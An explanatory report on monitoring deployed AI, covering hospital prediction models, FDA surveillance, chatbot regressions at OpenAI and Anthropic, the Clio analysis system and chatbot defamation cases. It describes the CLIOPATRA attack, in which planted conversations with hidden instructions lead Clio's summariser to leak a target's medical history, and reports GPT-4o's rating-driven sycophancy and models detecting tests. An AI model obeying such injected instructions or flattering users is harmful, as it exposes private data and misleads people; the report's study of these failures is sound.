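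Many hospitals do not check their prediction models on their own data. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, most of them from their health record supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models, which suggests that patients at poorer hospitals get less protection. The figures probably overstate ongoing monitoring, since a hospital that had tested its model only once could answer yes. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) says that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

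There is also little guidance on how to monitor, and the review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls for more. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan. Under it, staff review calibration and each patient group's c-statistic every quarter, and they revalidate the model if the outcome becomes more than 10% more or less common or the c-statistic falls below 0.72. This plan covers most of what a monitoring control needs, but effective treatment could set off both triggers. In the earlier example, recorded complications fall by about a third because the alerts work.

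The most workable arrangement is probably for the vendor and hospitals to share the monitoring. The vendor would pool results and tell every customer about a decline, and each hospital would test the model silently before launch and then check a sample of its own cases. The contract would need to specify who does what, because a hospital that assumes the vendor is watching for drift may not look for it.

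### The FDA's position

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and its guidance encourages manufacturers to monitor performance in real use. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. The review looked at gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have plans they didn't publish.

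Since a change in the law in 2022, manufacturers can agree future changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could retrain a model on data from new patients as long as the new version still caught at least 80% of cases in a set test. A plan makes it quicker to correct drift once someone has found it. Plans are voluntary, however, and a model that passes the test can still perform badly at a hospital unlike the one that supplied the test data.

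In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including which measures and data sources to use. It also asked what should trigger a closer look and how to respond when performance declines. Comments were due by December 1. The request imposed no duties. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, leaving more of it outside active oversight. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, published in August 2026, still describes surveillance after release as rarely funded and "even more rarely mandated".

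The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed revalidating devices at intervals that lengthen if their results are stable. Hospitals would not see the manufacturer's code and manufacturers would not see patient data, which would remove two common objections to sharing the work. However, a device could pass several checks and then drift during a long interval.

### Reports of harm to the FDA

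The FDA also runs MAUDE, a public database of reports about medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) names this reporting system as one way to monitor AI after release.

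The reporting system suits devices that visibly break, but a prediction model's errors are harder to recognise. When the Epic model failed to flag 1,709 stays with sepsis at Michigan, staff saw patients become ill without a warning, as also happens in hospitals with no model. A clinician would think to file a report only if they knew the model should have raised an alert and suspected that the missing alert had delayed treatment. The patient may never learn that a model scored her. False alerts usually cause no injury, so thousands of them could go unreported.

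The reports also lack a denominator, the number of patients on whom hospitals used the device. Twenty reports of missed sepsis could come from a model that misses 1% of cases or one that misses 67%. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* (2026), a review covering medical devices in general, lists this problem along with underreporting, incomplete information and late signals. It concludes that such data can suggest trends and questions for study but can't confirm that a device is safe. Some decision-support software isn't legally a device, so the reporting duties don't apply to it.

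The database can still reveal a severe fault that several hospitals notice independently, such as an update that stops all alerts. The database would be more useful for AI if each report gave the software version, the patient's score, the alert threshold and the time of treatment. Investigators could then look for similar cases in the hospital's logs, which also hold the total number of patients scored. A report doesn't trigger a review of the affected patient's care, so she has to ask the hospital for one.

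## Chatbots in service, 2023 to 2026

A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis alert with a diagnosis, even if the comparison is open to dispute. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, however, write free text on almost any subject, and nobody checks most of it. Their providers also change them often, so a chatbot can become less accurate while people's questions and the correct answers stay the same. This problem differs from drift because the system itself has changed.

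### Why open-ended text has no single error rate

Unlike a fraud flag, which is either right or wrong, a chatbot's answer can contain both true and false claims, so its error rate depends on what the grader counts. Suppose 100 answers contain 1,000 factual claims, 20 of which are false. The false claims appear in eight answers, one of which would lead the reader to do something harmful. The error rate is 2% if the grader counts false claims, 8% if she counts answers with any false claim, and 1% if she counts only harmful answers.

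The error rate also depends on what people ask. If people ask a chatbot only cookery and legal questions, and it gets 1% of the cookery questions and 10% of the legal ones wrong, its overall error rate is 1.9% when a tenth of the questions are legal and 2.8% when a fifth are. A chatbot that declines every hard question makes fewer false statements but is less useful. A chatbot can also answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another, because the software chooses its words partly at random.

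A provider or deployer can still measure something narrower, such as the share of answers to medical questions that contain a false claim. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people in the setting where a system will be used should choose what to measure. In its hypothetical example, a school fears that teachers and students will defer too readily to a chatbot, so evaluators look for changes in how carefully people review the chatbot's content. The paper acknowledges that many teams could not afford such studies alone.

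### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4, one of the two models behind ChatGPT, had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of both models on the same questions. In the revised version of the study, the models were given 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and had to say whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

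The researchers had told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's March version wrote out its working, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version did not follow the instruction and usually gave a one-word answer.

The first version of the study tested the models only on prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested them on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and reported the results in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that made this switch would drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero on a test made up only of primes, without getting any worse at telling primes from composites.

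Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do if prompted in the right way, from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from an initial training run that takes months. Providers then regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, a cheaper form of training. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed changed behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

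In the revised study, the March version classified about 70% of the composite numbers correctly, which seems to contradict part of their reply, but the two teams had chosen different numbers. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they are composite. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have identified the easy composites and defaulted to "prime" for the rest.

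In the code test, GPT-4 answered 50 programming problems, and the share of its answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but a company that fed its answers straight into other software would have seen nine in ten fail. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability.

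Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied by chance. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of opinion survey questions changed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% came from a change in the model.

GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions, such as how to make money illegally, in March and 5% in June, which most people would call an improvement. Its response rate on opinion questions fell from 98% to 22%, which is harder to judge. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

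### How providers check a chatbot in use

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests an updated model. Staff run it on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and experienced testers spend time talking to it. If it also passes the safety tests, OpenAI releases it to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which version they prefer and how they use it. Anthropic's engineers also release changes to small "canary" groups first, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

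Providers can combine several methods, each of which misses certain kinds of error:

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A small group gets the new version first | Rare errors, and faults that begin after the wider release |
| Comparison on live traffic | Some users get the new version, and staff compare ratings and usage | Errors that users like or do not notice |
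| Repeated fixed tests | Every version answers the same questions | Problems the questions do not cover |
| Graded samples | A person or another model checks a random sample of real answers | Rare errors, and mistakes by the grader |
| User ratings | Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Errors that users cannot recognise |
| Summaries of use | A model groups conversations by topic | Whether the answers were right |

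Fixed tests are also vulnerable to contamination, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed in a talk that October. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case its score will overstate how well it handles new questions.

User ratings cost little and cover every subject, but people who ask a question because they don't know the answer often can't tell that the answer is wrong. Suppose users mark down 5% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the share of answers marked down rises only from 1.08% to 1.12%. Detecting that would take about 420,000 answers, which a large provider can easily collect. But the share would also reach 1.12% if the error rate stayed at 2% and users began marking down 1.04% of correct answers instead of 1%, and collecting more ratings wouldn't show which change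 had occurred.

### How many answers to grade

A graded sample avoids this problem because the provider picks the answers at random and has someone check each one. Suppose the baseline error rate is 2% and the provider wants to detect a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ for the baseline rate and p₁ for the higher rate, the number of answers to grade is:

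n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting the higher error rate. The calculation gives a sample of about 1,400 answers. The provider would expect 28 errors in that sample at the baseline rate and 42 at the higher rate, and it would raise an alarm at 37 or more.

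This assumes that the provider knows the baseline exactly. If the 2% is an estimate from an earlier sample, the provider needs about 3,000 answers from each period. To monitor ten languages separately, it needs samples of that size for each language.

If a person takes ten minutes to check an answer, 1,400 answers take more than 230 hours. A provider can save time by using another model as the grader, but the grader makes mistakes too. Suppose it misses 10% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers:

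| Share of all answers | Error rate 2% | Error rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 1.80% | 2.70% |
| Correct but flagged | 4.90% | 4.85% |
| All flagged | 6.70% | 7.55% |

The provider sees a rise from 6.7% to about 7.6%. The increase is slightly smaller than the real one, and the many false flags make it harder to distinguish from random variation. With 1,400 answers, the chance of detecting the rise drops from 80% to about 36%. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 5,600 answers.

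A change in the grader can also look like a change in the chatbot. If the provider switches to a grader that wrongly flags 6% of correct answers, the share of answers flagged rises to 7.7% even though the chatbot's error rate is still 2%. To rule this out, people have to check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it did not flag, and repeat the check whenever the grader changes.

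### Clio and the privacy of conversations

Graded samples require someone, or another model, to read people's conversations, which can include medical or business secrets. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without staff having to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
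2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

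The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Analysts can use Clio, for example after a new feature launches, to look for problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic also used it to find cases where its safety filters reacted too often or too rarely.

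The 94% measures how well Clio sorts topics, not how often Claude's answers are right. Clio might show that thousands of people ask about tax forms, but someone would still have to grade a sample of the answers to check their accuracy. Discarding small groups also removes rare problems, such as a false statement about one private individual. The published analysis excluded business customers, so it did not cover many workplace uses.

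The privacy protection also has weaknesses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public dataset. The attacker in their scenario knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker submits many conversations resembling the target's, so that Clio groups them with it and the group is just large enough for Clio to keep. The attacker also hides instructions in these conversations for the summarising model to include the target's details. The attack revealed the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted details were almost always correct.

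Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers use it. Anthropic reported that independent testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not cover an attacker who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries, and that the pilot makes such an attack more likely. Their experiment doesn't show how often the attack would succeed in the live service, because an attacker might need to plant a very large number of conversations there.

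### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

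The update had generally done well on the fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

The training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

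OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to earn good ratings and then judged it partly by its ratings. A model that learns to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on such a test. Rao and colleagues describe a US government workshop where participants identified the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

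OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account doesn't include a breakdown of what users reported.

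Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination (making up facts), deception and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even if the user trial went well. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

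### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

In August 2025, three faults in the computers and software that run Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic had not changed the models themselves.

The first began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work between servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected during the incident. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

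The second fault, from August 25, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code.

The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). Claude calculates a probability for each possible token and picks at random from the more likely ones. Some steps of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they could give different answers for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only under certain conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

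Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Its tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Engineers also had limited access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected privacy but made the faults harder to reproduce.

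The fault affected so few requests that it was hard to detect by sampling, which helps explain the delay. If Claude's normal error rate had been 2% and half the misdirected answers had contained an error, a fault that affected 0.8% of requests would have raised the overall rate to about 2.4%. A sample of 1,400 answers would have failed to show the increase about 70% of the time. Anthropic could have found the fault sooner by comparing error rates between servers, since the errors would have been concentrated on a few of them.

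Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, a month after the fault began, but the fix took longer to reach every platform. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status page, marked the incident as resolved on September 17. The company developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems serving real users. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

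### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models. On March 4, engineers reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before it answers, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. On March 26, they changed how the program handles conversations that have been idle for an hour. The program was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, they told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail.

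Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning would slightly reduce answer quality, and the company accepted the trade-off until users objected. The fault in idle conversations went undetected in code reviews, automated tests and staff use. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop.

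Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled their subscriptions, that an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's replies to their complaints.

The companies' accounts give dates for each failure:

| Failure | Began | First fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 |
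| Claude: wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The table probably gives too favourable a picture. Companies wrote these accounts after many users had complained, so faults that nobody noticed do not appear. A false date in a history answer is harder for users to spot than Thai characters in the middle of a sentence.

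The 2025 improvements did not prevent the 2026 failures, perhaps because they focused on the servers, while the new problems came from Claude Code itself. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would test every change to the tool's system prompt on each model. It also said it would hold any change that might make answers worse for a waiting period, so that problems could appear, and then release it gradually.

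### The NIST report of March 2026

Rao and colleagues looked for wider patterns in their report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for specialists from government, companies, universities and civil society. Rao and colleagues put the total at more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures they list for the three workshops add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted passages from the papers in the same way, into six categories of monitoring:

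| Category | What an organisation checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether its servers and other infrastructure provide a consistent service |
| Human factors | How people interact with it, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality |
| Security | Whether it is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and other rules |
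| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects benefit people |

A fault can belong to several categories. The misdirected requests at Anthropic were an operational fault, but users experienced them as poor answers. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's change in how it distributed requests between servers. An organisation that gives each category to a separate team needs a shared record of changes, like the dated logs that US regulators recommended to banks in 1997.

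Workshop participants asked whether organisations had set baselines at all, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when performance moved too far from the baseline. Rao and colleagues list this as a gap but do not propose any values. They also note that some models can detect when someone is testing them, so a test score may be a poor baseline for behaviour in ordinary use.

Participants also commonly complained of a lack of ground truth, meaning they had too few high-quality sets of questions with verified answers. They asked how to combine human graders with model graders, since people can't keep up with a fast-growing service, but Rao and colleagues found no agreed answer. Deployers also often can't see how a supplier's model works or what it does with their data, and suppliers may not know how customers use their models.

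The report collects expert opinion, so it can't establish how common any of these problems are. Two of the three workshops were by invitation only. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

One participant warned that people are likely to ignore automatic feedback requests such as pop-up surveys, or to respond only when they are unhappy. People may also not report problems because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can, which is an obstacle for aggregated individual reporting too. Only the person using the chatbot can press the thumbs-down button. Someone the chatbot makes a false statement about may never see the conversation, though some who did find out have gone to court.

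## False statements about people by chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results.

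Wolf River could be harmed by the system without using it. Someone in that position can't tell how many people have seen the false answer, and asking the chatbot about herself may not help, since its answers vary. If 5% of answers about her contain a false accusation, she could ask 20 times and still have a 36% chance of never seeing it. If 10,000 other people each ask once, about 500 will see it.

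### Why there is no entry to correct

A language model has no file on each person, so a false statement can't be deleted from it the way a credit reporting agency deletes a wrong debt. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word, and anything the model has learned about a name is spread across numbers that it also uses for other subjects. The model composes a new answer each time, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

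Some false statements are mix-ups. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a former court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal, confusing him with people in the cases he had covered. Something similar may have happened to James Keene, an American author who once worked as a prison informant for the FBI to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

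Other statements have no apparent source. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI generated a claim that he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. In such cases, there may be no false web page to take down.

### Blocking, filtering, searching and retraining

A provider can try to suppress a false statement at several points, from the user's question to the model itself.

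| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves or breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name or a question | Any answer the block catches | Differently worded questions get through; true information disappears too, including about people with the same name |
| Filter finished answers | Known falsehoods, such as a name next to a particular crime | Paraphrases and new inventions get through; the filter may also remove accurate reports |
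| Add retrieved sources | Questions that reliable web pages answer | The model can misread the pages or confuse two people; the model itself is unchanged |
| Retrain the model | The tendency to produce the statement | Retraining is slow, can change other answers and doesn't guarantee that the statement won't return |

Starbuck's case shows that a narrow filter might achieve little. He is suing Google over 22 statements, which he dates to between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Four of them placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. A filter for that claim alone would not have blocked the other 18, which included accusations of rape, stalking, lying about military service and shooting a man in the leg.

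Letting a chatbot search the web has helped at least one person. ChatGPT once falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his children. It no longer does, and heise online reports that the privacy group noyb attributes the change to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. But the underlying model may still produce the story when it answers without searching, and searching helps little when there is almost no information about a person online.

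AI Overviews already work from retrieved pages, but they still make false statements. Each summary that Keene complained about linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. Wolf River says the sources Google cited about its supposed lawsuit did not contain the false statement either. A link can make matters worse, because it makes an invented claim look as if it has been checked.

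Retraining changes the model itself, but a provider is unlikely to retrain a model to correct one person's birthday. Removing a web page from the training data helps only if that page caused the error. Fine-tuning can also have side effects, as in 2023, when tests found that a new version of GPT-4 had changed its answers on several unrelated subjects.

### What happened to people who asked

The first person noyb represented against OpenAI was a public figure who had asked ChatGPT for his birthday. It repeatedly gave him wrong information, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. In its European privacy policy that year, OpenAI said that people could request corrections but that it might not be able to make every one. They could then ask it to remove their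 information from ChatGPT's output, which for a public figure means losing the true information as well.

Keene says he told Google about the false statements twice in late May 2025 and a third time after June 27. He says Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that on June 15, 2026, an AI Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina, as another had a year earlier. He says an AI Overview also called him a former drug "kingpin" in September 2026.

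Starbuck's attempts began with Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware court ruling on his suit, sets out his account, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage:

- On December 13, 2023, he posted on X that Bard was saying false things about him, and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day.
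- On February 24, 2024, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
- On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he wrote to Google, and its legal department received both letters.
- On August 14, two days after the second letter, Google's AI produced the first five of the 22 statements in his suit.

In a similar German case, two publishers sent Google a formal legal warning after finding that AI Overviews associated them with scams. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on February 10, 2026, after the warning, returned an answer similar in substance to the earlier ones.

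These cases can't show how often requests succeed. People whose requests succeed have no reason to sue, so court records contain mostly failures. The cases do suggest that a useful request should include the exact question, the product, the date, the full answer with its links, and evidence of the truth. The exact question matters because different searches can bring up the same falsehood. Keene found the same false statement under both "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", so blocking the answer to the first search would not have stopped the second.

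A single answer without the false statement is weak evidence that it has been corrected. To be 95% confident that the statement now appears in fewer than 5% of answers to a question, the person would need 59 independent answers without it.

### Accuracy and rectification in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to correction whether or not they use the service. This right is separate from the complaint procedure in the EU AI Act. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including false information. It does not protect companies, so Wolf River could not have relied on it even if the company had been based in Europe.

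Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay.

The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, with up to two more if the request is complex. It can ask for more proof of identity if it reasonably doubts who is asking. If it refuses the request, it must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

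The phrase about purposes can be read in two ways. Under one reading, a chatbot's purposes include giving facts, because someone who asks "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" wants facts about a real man, and the provider knows that people use chatbots in this way. This reading seems closer to the aim of the law, which is to protect the person the data describe. But a provider can argue that a chatbot exists to generate likely text, so an occasional false sentence is not inaccurate for that purpose.

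### The noyb complaints

noyb filed the complaint about the wrong birthday in Austria on April 29, 2024. On March 20, 2025, it filed a second one, for Holmen, with Norway's data protection authority. In noyb's *Complaint* (2025), it accuses OpenAI of violating Article 5(1)(d).

ChatGPT told Holmen that he had killed two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The story included true details of his life, which could make it more convincing to someone who knew him. Holmen told noyb he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

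Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries into ChatGPT in spring 2023, well before these complaints. Poland's followed a complaint from Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, about invented details in his biography. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, set up a task force that April to coordinate the inquiries.

Enforcement has achieved little so far. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* sums up the record as one fine and "zero survivors". By that count, neither noyb complaint had led to a penalty by the time of the annulment, almost two years after the first complaint and one year after the second. The GDPR allows fines of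 up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but the distant possibility of a fine does little for a person who needs an answer changed quickly.

### Whether a warning is enough

Providers argue that their systems predict words and unavoidably make errors, and that they tell users so. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI in its first US defamation case, stressed that the company "meticulously warns users" about made-up answers. Google told a US court in January 2026 that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026).

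A lawyer for noyb rejected this argument in TechCrunch's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, saying that a company can't spread false information and then add a small note that it may be untrue. In May 2024, the regulators' task force accepted that warnings help users understand a chatbot's limits, but concluded that they do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

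On May 28, 2026, the Munich court that heard the publishers' case went further, though under defamation law, and held Google directly liable for the false statements, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. As Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, the judges replied that an AI Overview is a self-contained statement and that nothing in this one suggested it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google said it would appeal.

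The publishers waited almost four months for the order after sending their warning on February 2. That is slow for a business losing customers, but much faster than either noyb complaint.

Warnings may also fail to prevent harm in practice. According to Wolf River's evidence, a customer contacted the company in March 2025 about the supposed lawsuit. The chief executive explained that Google's statements were false, but the customer still cancelled a contract worth $150,000. If the chief executive's denial did not save the contract, a general warning about possible mistakes probably would not have saved it either.

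### The US defamation cases

To win a defamation case in the United States, a person must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault. Private individuals usually need to prove only that the defendant was careless. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

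Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why Section 230 does not protect companies from liability for text that their own AI generates. The main disputes have therefore been about what readers believed and what the companies knew.

**Walters v. OpenAI.** In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI that June. On May 19, 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after both sides had gathered evidence.

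The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The journalist had seen several warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that he sat on the foundation's board and found the claim suspicious. The judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, according to the ABA Journal. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

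The case is a weaker precedent for providers than it first appears, because its outcome depended on one unusually well-informed reader who did not believe what he read. It may help a provider less when a customer has cancelled a contract because of a false statement.

**Wolf River Electric v. Google.** Wolf River sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. A letter delivered to Google with the lawsuit put Wolf River's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and the company later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, so a judge sent it back to state court in January 2026. That ruling did not consider whether Google had defamed anyone. Volokh thinks the case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to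 particular lost contracts (*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

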